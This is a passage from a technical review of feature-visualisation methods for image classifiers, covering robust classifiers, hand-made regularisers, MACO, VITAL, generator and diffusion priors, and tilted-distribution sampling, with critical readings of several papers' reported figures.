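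Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, applied the same idea to class scores. They drew a blurry starting image from a distribution fitted to photographs of a class, then altered it to raise the class score while staying within a fixed distance of the starting image. The resulting images had an Inception Score, which rewards images that a separate network classifies confidently, of 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, they scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their samples being "essentially adversarial examples", which would also make the scoring network confident. Even recognisable images can therefore have an inflated score. Some of their robust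 horse-and-zebra classifiers also relied on backgrounds, so robustness did not rule out shortcuts.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation for the clearer images. They assume that photographs lie on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. A small change u can then be split into a part along the surface and a part pointing off it. For very small changes, the score changes by about ∇s·u. If u is random noise with variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇s‖². For the off-surface part of the noise alone, it is σ²‖∇s_off‖², where ∇s_off is the off-surface part of the gradient. Dividing one by the other gives

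‖∇s_off‖² / ‖∇s‖²

This is the share of the network's sensitivity, and equally of its gradient, that lies in directions leading away from realistic images. A network with a small share is off-manifold robust, and its gradient mostly points towards other realistic images. In the toy score 2a + 3b, realistic images lie on the line b = 0, so the share is 9/13, or 69 per cent. Training for robustness would shrink the coefficient 3, because a large coefficient on b increases the possible damage without helping classification. It would shrink the 2 less, because classification depends on a.

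To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained small ResNets to different degrees of robustness with several methods. They compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that independently estimates which changes make an image more realistic. As robustness increased, the networks first became less sensitive to off-surface changes, and their gradients came to resemble the diffusion model's. With still more robustness, the networks also stopped responding to realistic changes, so both the resemblance and the accuracy fell. The clearest gradients therefore came from moderately robust networks. Srinivas and colleagues do not prove that robust training must have this effect.

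More recent work shows that meaningful gradients don't guarantee human-like classification. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time on its own pictures. The average had to be half, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given choice. Testing 17 other robust classifiers on the same pictures was more informative. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Salvatore and colleagues also found that more robust networks accept a narrower range of images, but that even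 the most robust of their 18 networks accept far more than people would.

### Whose features the clear picture shows

An analyst who wants to explain an ordinary classifier might train a robust copy and visualise that instead. The images would be clearer, but they would show the features of a different network. The robust ImageNet classifier behind Santurkar and colleagues' images was only 45 per cent accurate. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) says that adversarial training fundamentally alters what a network learns, and that the gain in clarity for images does not carry over to all other types of data. In *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025) studied networks designed to be easier to inspect and found that different classes used more separate sets of internal paths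 after adversarial training than after ordinary training. A clear image from a robust copy can suggest what to look for in the ordinary network, but the analyst still has to check whether it is there.

An ordinary network may have learned about the object even if the search produces a noisy image. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) obtained good images from ordinary networks by changing how the search runs, and concludes that these networks retain much of the information needed to generate images.

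*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to guide an image generator, on the grounds that nobody can alter the classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting the training loss. This applies to the gradients of the probabilities, but not to those of the class scores, because adding the same term to every class score leaves the loss unchanged, even on altered photographs. Robust training therefore cannot rule out such a term.

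Robustness also matters when comparing a classifier before and after an update. If only the first round of training was adversarial, the image for an old class could turn from a clear shape into noise because the network has become less robust, even if it still recognises that class.

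## Hand-made constraints that make the images recognisable

Adversarial training changes the network, so an analyst who wants to picture an ordinary classifier has to constrain the search instead. The usual way is to subtract a penalty from the score:

x* = argmaxₓ [ s(x) − λR(x) ]

R(x) is the regulariser, a number that is large when an image does not look like a photograph, and λ sets its weight. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out that it is hard to find a regulariser that perfectly matches the structure of natural images, so researchers use simple stand-ins such as smoothness.

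A hand-made constraint may remove artefacts of the search, but it may also remove something the classifier uses. Suppose a score gives two neighbouring pixels the weights 3 and 1. The image that maximises the score minus a penalty of 0.5(x₁² + x₂²) is (3, 1). Adding a smoothness penalty of 0.75(x₁ − x₂)² changes it to (2.25, 1.75), so the contrast between the pixels falls from 2 to 0.5 and the score from 10 to 8.5. The smoothness penalty reduces the contrast by the same amount whether the difference between the weights is left over from random initialisation or the classifier learned it from cats' whiskers.

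*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) defends such constraints by arguing that people use classifiers on natural images, so how classifiers behave on other images is of little interest. This is a good reason to exclude static, but not to weaken whiskers, which also appear in natural images.

### Limits on pixel values and contrast

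The simplest regulariser is the squared norm that Simonyan and colleagues used, R(x) = ‖x‖², which shrinks all pixels by the same fraction at each step. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues explain in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) that this stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. The penalty hides little of what the classifier responds to, but it isn't very effective against fine-grained noise, because shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves the norm unchanged.

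Mahendran and Vedaldi replaced the square with a sixth power. Doubling a pixel's value then multiplies its penalty by 64 instead of 4, so the penalty is tiny for ordinary pixels and large for extreme ones. They also capped pixels at twice a typical value, but the cap alone was not enough because pixels tended to end up at the limit.

Total variation does depend on how the pixels are arranged. It adds up the differences between neighbours:

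R(x) = Σ [ (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² ]^(β/2)

Here i and j are the row and column of a pixel. Consider a row of pixels that rises from 0 to 1. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 whether the rise is a single jump or four steps of 0.25. With β = 2, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.25 for the four steps. The exponent therefore determines whether sharp edges are penalised more than gradual ones.

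In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) saw the effect when they reconstructed photographs from a network's internal activations. Their reconstructions contained isolated spikes with β = 1. Raising β to 2 removed the spikes but made the images look washed out, because the penalty also weakened real edges.

An analyst can sometimes show that a pattern did not come from the constraint. Some reconstructions from deep layers had large green areas. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that these probably came from the networks, because their penalty only encourages smoothness and applies equally to every colour. An analyst can't use this reasoning to find patterns that the penalty has removed.

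### Blurring the image and clipping weak pixels

Instead of subtracting a penalty, Yosinski and colleagues adjusted the image after every step:

x ← r(x + η∇s(x))

The operation r returns a slightly more regular version of the image. They tried four versions of it:

- Decay multiplies every pixel by a number just below 1, which has nearly the same effect as the squared-norm penalty.
- Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, usually once every four steps to save time.
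- Clipping by norm sets the faintest pixels to zero, up to a chosen percentile.
- Clipping by contribution sets to zero the pixels that matter least to the activation. It estimates a pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient, adding up the three colours and ignoring the sign.

Almost every pixel has some gradient, so the background gradually fills with patterns that each add a little to the activation. The other two operations don't address this problem. Clipping removes these patterns and leaves only the main object. But if the classifier gets much of its evidence for "camel" from many faint patches of sand, clipping could remove the sand and make the classifier look less dependent on background than it is.

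Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of constraint settings and chose four by looking at the images. For the class "gorilla", the four differed in whether they produced fine detail or broad shapes, and in whether they filled the image or left only sparse outlines of important regions. These differences came from the constraints, since the network and the class stayed the same. They recommend looking at all four images together. Features that appear under several combinations are less likely to be products of just one, though all four could still hide the same feature.

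Like total variation, blurring removes edges along with noise. According to *Feature Visualization*, this is because blurring amounts to penalising higher frequencies more heavily. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but largely preserves its edges, is slightly better.

### Random shifts, scaling and rotation

Another approach is to require that the image still works after small random changes. If τ is a random shift, rotation or change of size, the search maximises the average score over all of them:

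x* = argmaxₓ E_τ[ s(τ(x)) ]

In practice, the analyst applies a new random transformation to the image at every step, which suppresses noise. For example, if a detector gives a row of 100 pixels alternating weights of +1 and −1, and each pixel value is limited to ±1, the best image alternates in the same way and scores 100. Shifting it by one pixel changes the sign of every product, so the score becomes −100, and the average score over both positions is 0. A wide bright area shifted by one pixel keeps almost all of its score from a detector for bright areas.

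Mahendran and Vedaldi shifted the image by up to about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring positions in the layer they were studying. They explain that shifting compensates for the coarse sampling in the early layers, which also contributes to the grid patterns in the gradient. Shifting gave their "tree frog" image larger and crisper structures. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

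Requiring an image to keep its score when shifted is better justified than requiring it to be smooth. A photograph of a frog still shows a frog after a shift of a few pixels, and a classifier usually gives it a similar score. If an optimised image loses its score after such a shift, the score depended on something that matters little for photographs. However, some classifiers rely on detail at an exact position, such as a mark that a medical scanner prints in the corner of every image. Large shifts could blur or remove this mark, which may be what the analyst most needs to see.

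### Searching in Fourier space

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to patterns that change with every pixel. Because broad waves dominate photographs, *Feature Visualization* optimises the waves instead of the pixels and favours the broad ones:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here z holds the adjustable numbers, w multiplies each by a fixed factor that is smaller for finer waves, and F⁻¹ turns the result into pixels. Plain gradient ascent applies the factor twice, once when the gradient passes back to z and once when the change in z passes forward to the image, so a wave with a factor of 0.1 grows at a hundredth of the speed of one with a factor of 1. Olah and colleagues also separated the colours, because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together.

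Unlike a penalty, this doesn't change the objective. Any image is still possible, and fine detail can still build up if the gradient consistently favours it. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving over very long runs, which suggests that it was slowly approaching a similar result. But with all other constraints switched off, the Fourier version still had less high-frequency noise.

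Yosinski and colleagues tentatively explain the noise by how strongly a network's first-layer filters respond to photographs. The five edge filters for the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five filters for the highest frequencies. The next layer may need larger weights on the high-frequency filters for them to have any influence, and these weights would then amplify fine detail in the gradient. If so, the classifier does use fine detail, but the search adds far more of it than any photograph contains. Rescaling would then restore the balance by slowing the build-up of fine detail without removing it.

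Researchers still combine these methods. *SALVE* uses the squared norm, total variation and random transformations to visualise the features of sparse autoencoders. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies similar constraints to features inside diffusion models. It divides the gradient by frequency and blurs it less and less as the search goes on, so that broad shapes form before details.

### Fixing the spectrum: MACO

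On large modern networks, the Fourier method fails no matter how many transformations the analyst adds. To find out why, Fel and colleagues used a vision transformer to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then compared the average strength of each frequency with that in real photographs. The optimised images had much more energy in the high frequencies, unlike those made with older networks such as VGG. Slowing down the high frequencies was apparently no longer enough.

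Their method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), fixes the strength of every wave. Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which sets where its peaks fall. MACO sets r to the average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phase:

φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[ s(τ(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)))) ]

The search can move fine detail around but can't increase the total amount, and there is no λ to tune. Fel and colleagues chose to optimise the phase because experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. They also added random noise and took random crops that covered about a quarter of the image on average.

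Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method on two vision transformers and a large convolutional network, ResNetV2, using 500 classes. Their plausibility score measures how far an image is from real photographs of its class in the network's internal representation, so lower is better. On the transformer ViT, it was 1,097 for MACO and 1,817 for the Fourier method. MACO's Fréchet Inception Distance was only slightly better, at 241.7 against 257.8. Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 82 to 97 per cent of the MACO images made from ResNetV2, against 20 to 64 per cent of the Fourier images. MACO also did better in a test with people.

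The fixed spectrum is only part of the reason, as a further experiment on the transformer FlexiViT shows.

| Method | Distance from real photographs of the class | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier, no transformations | 735.9 | 12.4 |
| Fourier, with its usual transformations | 673.3 | 3.2 |
| MACO, no noise or crops | 707.3 | 11.7 |
| MACO, with noise and crops | 617.9 | 5.1 |

Without transformations, fixing the spectrum brings the images slightly closer to photographs and lowers the score only a little. Noise and crops bring them much closer but lower the score by more than half. Some of that lost score must have come from patterns that no photograph contains, but we can't tell from the figures whether all of it did.

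*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* adopts MACO because it "ensures" that images stay within the distribution of natural images. This claim is too strong, because MACO only holds the magnitude at each frequency to the average. Giving every wave in a photograph a random phase keeps all the magnitudes the same, but the result looks something like a cloudy texture. The constraint can also exclude real photographs. For example, a picture of a picket fence has an unusually large magnitude at the frequency of its slats, which MACO doesn't allow.

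Fel and colleagues concede that a visualisation may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal what a model uses, including spurious features, and that it would then score worse on their measures. A spurious feature is one that accompanies a class in the training data without being part of it. MACO can easily show green grass behind a cow, because the grass is a broad area of colour. A faint, regular pattern left by one camera model is much harder to show, even if the classifier depends on it, so a MACO image without visible spurious features does not rule them out.

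### Matching the features of real images: VITAL

For each class, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) records the activations of 50 real photographs in several layers of the network. It then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution in each channel, instead of maximising the activation.

VITAL compares distributions by sorting the values in each channel. Suppose a channel has four positions and responds to dogs' eyes. In the real photographs its sorted activations average 0, 0, 1 and 5, because eyes fill only a small part of a picture. An optimised image covered in eyes might have 5, 6, 6 and 7. VITAL compares the two lists in order, from smallest to largest, and the average squared difference here is (25 + 36 + 25 + 4)/4 = 22.5. Reducing this difference means removing most of the eyes. Maximising activation doesn't penalise the extra eyes, which is why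 images made that way tend to repeat the same element. Sorting also discards the positions of the values, and VITAL's images often have the right parts in the wrong arrangement, as in its pictures of ambulances.

For units inside the network, matching all activations would include irrelevant ones. For example, a unit that detects ears often fires on photographs that contain grass, and other channels respond to the grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, which gives the grass channels little weight. They estimate relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an activation back through the layers.

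They compared four methods on a ResNet-50, including DeepInversion, which raises the class score and also uses feature statistics. The first column of results gives the share of images that the ResNet-50 assigns to the intended class, and the last gives the share that CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, assigns to it.

| Method | Correct by ResNet-50 (%) | Fréchet Inception Distance | Correct by CLIP (%) |
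|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3 | 422.4 | 6.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 360.7 | 12.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 35.8 | 29.9 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 58.8 | 66.6 |

CLIP recognised 69.1 per cent of real photographs, barely more than the percentage of VITAL's images it recognised. The CLIP column is the most informative, because the distances are biased in VITAL's favour: they use features of the same ResNet-50 whose activations VITAL matches.

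For the class "Maltese dog", for example, the ResNet-50 labels the MACO image a silky terrier with a probability of 0.41, and "coral reef" ranks second at 0.20. It gives VITAL's image a probability of 0.98 for "Maltese dog", about the same as for a real photograph. The search ignores the other class scores, so fur shared by both breeds could explain the terrier, but it can't explain the coral reef. Görgün and colleagues conclude that MACO adds irrelevant features that mislead the network.

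MACO's low accuracy here is hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, in which other classifiers recognised most of its images. The two studies used different networks and image sizes. Size alone has a large effect. When Görgün and colleagues made MACO images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 224 by 224, they found the larger images easier to read, but the ResNet-50 classified only 2.1 per cent of them correctly. Part of the gap between the methods may therefore come from the settings.

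MACO also did poorly on 90 units inside the ResNet-50. A MACO image activated its unit more strongly than one of the unit's 50 most activating photographs in only about 26 per cent of comparisons, against 56 per cent for VITAL. Before presenting a MACO image as the input that excites a unit most, it is worth checking whether ordinary photographs excite the unit more.

But VITAL's better results don't settle whether its images show what the classifier uses, because the class score does not appear in its objective. If dogs' legs activate some channels but have no effect on the decision, an image that matches all the activations will still have legs. Görgün and colleagues tested this by adding relevance to their class images. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the version without relevance showed the whole mushroom, while the version with relevance concentrated on the cap and lost the stem. They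 describe this as a trade-off between an image that people understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. The class images in the comparison were made without relevance, so by that standard they are easier to understand but less faithful.

The photographs also influence the result. When Görgün and colleagues contaminated the reference set with 20 images from other classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, although the ResNet-50 had not changed and still classified 99.9 per cent of the images correctly.

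This matters when an analyst compares a classifier before and after an update. MACO needs only an average spectrum, which the analyst can compute once and keep. VITAL needs photographs of the old class, which may no longer exist. If they do, the analyst has to use the same ones for both versions, because different photographs could change the picture. Even with identical constraints, two similar pictures are weak evidence that the classifier behaves as before, because the update may have altered its response to something the constraints keep out of both pictures.

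## Image priors learned from data

VITAL uses 50 photographs of one class as its standard for a plausible image. An image generator, a neural network that turns a short list of numbers (a code) into a picture, can learn what plausible images look like from more than a million photographs of many kinds. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) placed a generator in front of a classifier and optimised the code instead of the pixels.

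### Searching the code of a generator

Their method, DGN-AM, looks for the code

y* = argmax_y [ s(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

where G(y) is the image that the generator draws from code y. Both networks stay fixed. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the score through the classifier to the pixels, and from there through the generator to the code.

The generator had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet. Its training rewarded images that matched the original photograph, produced similar activations in CaffeNet, and were classified as real by a second network. The chosen layer has 4,096 units, so the search adjusts 4,096 numbers instead of the 154,587 pixel values in CaffeNet's input. The generator cannot produce most patterns of static, whatever values those 4,096 numbers take.

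If a classifier scores a two-pixel image (a, b) as 2a + 3b, a search over pixels moves mostly along b, even when b is 0 in every training image. The result is static. A generator trained on the same images produces only images of the form (a, 0), so the gradient with respect to its input code includes the 2 but not the 3. Searching over codes therefore avoids the static without any penalty term. But if the classifier is later given images in which b varies, this generator can't be used to find out how strongly the classifier will react to them.

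Nguyen and colleagues produced whole objects from codes for fully connected layers, where each unit draws on the entire image. Codes for convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, perhaps because each number affects only a small area and the search can't coordinate these areas to form one robin instead of four. They also kept each number in the code within the range that real photographs produce, which improved the images substantially. They chose the remaining settings by looking at the generated images, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its neuron and how recognisable it was.

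To find out whether the realism came from the generator alone, they trained three new classifiers with 2,000 classes each, half of ordinary photographs and half of altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for one classifier, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. Although the generator had seen only ordinary photographs, it produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail for the altered classes, and coherent objects for the ordinary ones. The classifier can therefore make the generator produce images very different from its training data.

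A second test concerned classes whose generated images lacked a clear shape. The image for "school bus" did not show a whole bus in a standard pose. Only 2 per cent of the training photographs for that class did, compared with 31 per cent for "table lamp". When the researchers moved the standard views of five such classes into separate classes and retrained the network, the images generated for the new classes showed complete objects, which showed that the structure had been missing because of the training data.

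A CaffeNet trained on a tenth of the photographs classified only 20.2 per cent of validation images correctly, compared with 57.4 per cent for the normal version. The images generated from it were worse but still recognisable, so a recognisable image of an old class after an update doesn't show that the classifier still identifies that class reliably. Changes in the images can be informative, though. In snapshots taken during training, the images for "swimming trunks" first showed people against blue ocean and only later the clothing.

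The generator also works better with some networks than others. Image quality was lower for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, and lower still for a ResNet-50, although both classify photographs more accurately than CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the generator was trained on CaffeNet's activations, or because gradients are harder to pass through deeper networks. The generated images are therefore a safer basis for comparing two versions of one network than two different designs.

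### A learned prior and added noise

DGN-AM tends to return nearly the same image from different starting points. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it gave close-ups of a single plant on a green background. These resembled the photographs that activate the class most, but the class as a whole is more varied. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, treated the problem as one of sampling. By Bayes' rule, the probability of image x given class c is proportional to p(x)p(c|x), where p(x) says how plausible the image is and p(c|x) is the class probability. Their update has one term for each factor and one for noise:

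x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(c|x) + noise of size ε₃

The first term makes the image more like photographs in general, the second makes it more like the class, and the noise stops it from settling on one peak. If the three are balanced correctly, the image visits each region roughly in proportion to that region's probability.

Nobody has a formula for p(x), but a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise of variance σ², provides its gradient:

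∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

Here R(x) is the cleaned-up image. Suppose x is a single number from a standard Gaussian distribution and σ is 0.1. For x = 2, the best guess at the clean value is 2/1.01, or 1.980, so the formula gives −1.98, close to the true gradient of −2. A denoiser therefore corrects an image in the direction that makes it more plausible.

Older methods can be written as the same update with particular values of (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃). The search for fooling images uses (0, 1, 0), so it has no prior and no noise. A squared-norm penalty corresponds to (λ, 1, 0) with a Gaussian prior, which treats the pixels of a photograph as independent.

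The best version of the method applied the update to codes instead of pixels and used the generator and the network that computes codes from images together as the denoiser. Its images were much more varied than DGN-AM's. For a unit in AlexNet that others had identified as a face detector, it produced human faces, dog faces and the windows of a house. The sizes that worked best for the update's three terms were 10⁻⁵, 1 and 10⁻¹⁷. With so little noise and such unequal weights, the procedure is closer to a search with a learned regulariser than to sampling from p(x|c), and the variety must have come mostly from the learned prior.

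Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions. The system could then draw red and blue cars on request, but it failed on "people" and "giraffe", which were not categories in the generator's training set. A learned prior makes fooling images rarer, but some unrecognisable images still scored highly for their caption.

### Steering a diffusion model with a prompt

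Later work replaced these generators with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. Many take a text prompt that guides what they draw. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, optimise the prompt:

t* = argmax_t E_z[ log P_c(G(z, t)) ]

G(z, t) is the image that the model generates from noise z and prompt t. Sampling new noise at every optimisation step ensures that the prompt works in general, not just for one picture. The method optimises a "soft prompt", a list of vectors like those that represent words inside the model, except that they need not match actual words. Passing gradients through hundreds of denoising steps would take too much computation, so the method uses a faster model with fewer than ten steps.

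DiffExplainer's images for CaffeNet's "bee" class showed flowers but no bee, and those for "dog sled" showed dogs, snow and trees but no sled. DGN-AM generated bees for "bee", but Pennisi and colleagues argue that its generator can hide a classifier's biases because it reproduces the kinds of images it learned from. Their result shows that flowers alone can raise the probability of "bee", but a bee may raise it too, so the result doesn't show that the DGN-AM image is wrong. DGN-AM also maximised the class score, whereas DiffExplainer maximised the logarithm of the probability, which favours whatever separates a class from its competitors. Flowers may separate "bee" well from competitors such as flies and beetles.

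In one study, 100 graduate students rated how closely generated images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for images from a pixel-based method. However, DiffExplainer's searches were unstable, and some starting seeds led to unclear images.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words, so that the prompt becomes part of the explanation. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, fills the gaps in a sentence, and the diffusion model generates an image from it. The search adjusts only a few vectors placed before the sentence, which change the words BERT predicts. The gradient reaching these vectors was too weak on its own, so DEXTER also records which word has given the best average result in each gap and pushes BERT's predictions towards that word. A search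 takes about ten minutes per class.

One study sampled 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes and measured how many activated the intended class. The classifier relied on features of the object for half the classes and on spurious features, such as the background, for the other half.

| Source of the prompt | Object classes | Spurious classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 86.4 | 43.1 |
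| Description by ChatGPT | 78.5 | 41.2 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 47.7 | 33.2 |
| DEXTER | 87.9 | 63.0 |

For the object classes, prompting the diffusion model with just the class name works almost as well as running the whole search. The model can already generate an ordinary picture of a table lamp, and the classifier labels that picture correctly. A high success rate on these classes is therefore little evidence that the search has discovered anything. The search does help with the spurious classes, where a high classifier score requires more than the named object, but the results varied so much between classes that 15 are too few to determine the size of the gain.

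Carnemolla and colleagues also started searches with misleading words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". DEXTER still recovered features of the right class, so it doesn't just return the words it started with.

### One maximum or many samples

All these methods combine a score with some idea of what images are like. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask what the combination should produce. A search that maximises s(x) − λR(x) also maximises exp(s(x) − λR(x)), because the exponential function preserves order. It therefore returns the single most probable point of the distribution

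π(x) ∝ exp(s(x) − λR(x))

and the regulariser acts as a prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)). A smoothness penalty, for instance, amounts to a belief that smooth images are the most common. Zhou and colleagues object both to this makeshift prior and to the reduction of a whole distribution to one point.

They propose to describe a feature by a distribution q. Images from q should activate the feature strongly on average, and q should otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution p of natural images. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same:

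minimise KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log(q(x)/p(x)) ] subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

The solution follows in a few lines. For any β ≥ 0, define the tilted distribution

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(βs(x))]

Taking logarithms gives log(q_β/p) = βs − log Z. For any other candidate q, this means that

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βE_q[s] − log Z

The first term on the right is never negative, and a permitted q has E_q[s] ≥ m, so KL(q‖p) is at least βm − log Z. If we choose β so that the average activation under q_β is exactly m, then q_β reaches this bound. No other permitted distribution does, because the first term is zero only for q = q_β. Such a β is easy to find, since the average activation rises steadily with β. If natural images already meet the requirement, β is 0 and q is p.

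To see how tilting works, suppose 90 per cent of photographs have activation 0, 9 per cent have activation 1 and 1 per cent have activation 3. With β = 1, their weights become 0.9, 0.245 and 0.201, which makes the new shares 67, 18 and 15 per cent. The average activation rises from 0.12 to 0.63. Images with activation 3 are now 15 times as common, but weaker ones remain. As β grows without limit, the share of images with activation 3 approaches 100 per cent.

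Images that activate a feature only weakly can help explain what it detects. One feature that Zhou and colleagues examined responded weakly to green surfaces with court markings and strongly to a tennis ball, so a search for the maximum would have suggested a ball detector.

Collecting the photographs whose activation is above a threshold also gives a distribution. This distribution meets the requirement when the required average is set to its own average activation, so the derivation shows that the tilted distribution with the same average is at least as close to p. A threshold also discards photographs just below it, however similar they are to the ones it keeps.

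### A maximum that resembles no typical input

In high dimensions, the most probable point can be very unlike anything a distribution produces. Let p be a standard Gaussian distribution in 10,000 dimensions, so that each coordinate varies independently around 0 with variance 1, and let the activation be the first coordinate, s(x) = x₁. With β = 3, the regularised search maximises

3x₁ − ½‖x‖²

and its answer is (3, 0, 0, …, 0), a point of length 3.

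The tilted distribution is proportional to exp(3x₁ − ½‖x‖²). Completing the square turns the part with x₁ into −½(x₁ − 3)², so the first coordinate now varies around 3 and the other 9,999 are unchanged. The squared length averages 10,000 + 9 = 10,009, because the variance of each coordinate contributes 1 and the shift in the first contributes 3². The length of a sample is therefore close to 100, usually within 1 or 2. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound which implies that the chance of a length below 50 is less than 10⁻⁶¹⁰. The density is highest where x₁ = 3 and every other coordinate is 0, but there is almost no volume near that point.

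Requiring the search to return a point of the right length, as in the method of Erhan and colleagues, doesn't help. If that length is 100, the search returns (100, 0, 0, …, 0), which has an activation of 100, while samples have activations around 3.

The point (3, 0, 0, …, 0) is still a very good explanation of the unit, because it shows immediately that the unit responds only to the first coordinate. This is hard to see in a single sample, where several of the 10,000 coordinates will exceed 3 by chance. A viewer would have to compare many samples, and their average would approach (3, 0, 0, …, 0), the same point that the search found. The example therefore proves that a maximum is not typical of the inputs that activate a unit, but not that it summarises them poorly. Real features are rarely this simple, and samples are more useful for a feature that responds to both courts and balls, because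 an average would be a blur.

### EnergyDPS

Zhou and colleagues sample from the tilted distribution by using a diffusion model as p and steering it with the feature's activation, without a text prompt. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, predicts the clean image x̂₀ from the current noisy image and computes the feature's activation on x̂₀. It then adds a small multiple of β∇s(x̂₀) to the next image, with the gradient taken with respect to the current noisy image.

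This is an approximation. Early in the process, a noisy image might turn into a ball on the left or a ball on the right. The predicted clean image is an average of the two and may contain no clear ball, so its activation can be low even though both outcomes would activate the feature. The proof that the method samples correctly covers only an ideal version with a different correction at each noise level, which nobody knows how to compute in general. *Noise Conditional Variational Score Distillation* (2025) calls the errors from this kind of shortcut "irreducible". *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) argues that the procedure EnergyDPS builds on is closer to maximising than to sampling. If that also holds for EnergyDPS, it partly returns to the kind of search it was meant to replace. EnergyDPS also stops steering whenever the activation passes a set cap, and the formula for the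 tilted distribution has no such cap.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. They trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on one of its middle layers and picked 100 features at random from those with high activations. For each feature, they made four images with each of EnergyDPS, MACO and DiffExplainer, and tuned the methods to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models then rated each set of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly it showed a shared concept, with the method names hidden.

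| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

The paper's headline human ratings average 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. These averages match only the first three raters' scores. With all four raters, the averages are 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79, which keeps EnergyDPS first but puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer. Every rater preferred EnergyDPS, but the size of its lead over MACO depends heavily on the third rater. The paper also gets MACO's full name wrong and says it optimises pixels, when it actually optimises phases, so the comparison may be unfair to MACO.

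The ratings measure whether viewers saw a clear concept, not whether it was the concept the feature responds to. A good image generator draws clear objects, so four clear pictures of dogs would score well even if the feature responded to something in the background. The matched activations, which averaged about 15 to 17, do show that the images from all three methods excited their features.

DiffExplainer's low ratings are consistent with another argument in the paper. A prompt can only select a distribution that the text-guided model can produce, and the best of these can be no closer to p than the unrestricted solution. This restriction may matter little for a class such as "bee", but many internal features have no name. On one feature, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15.

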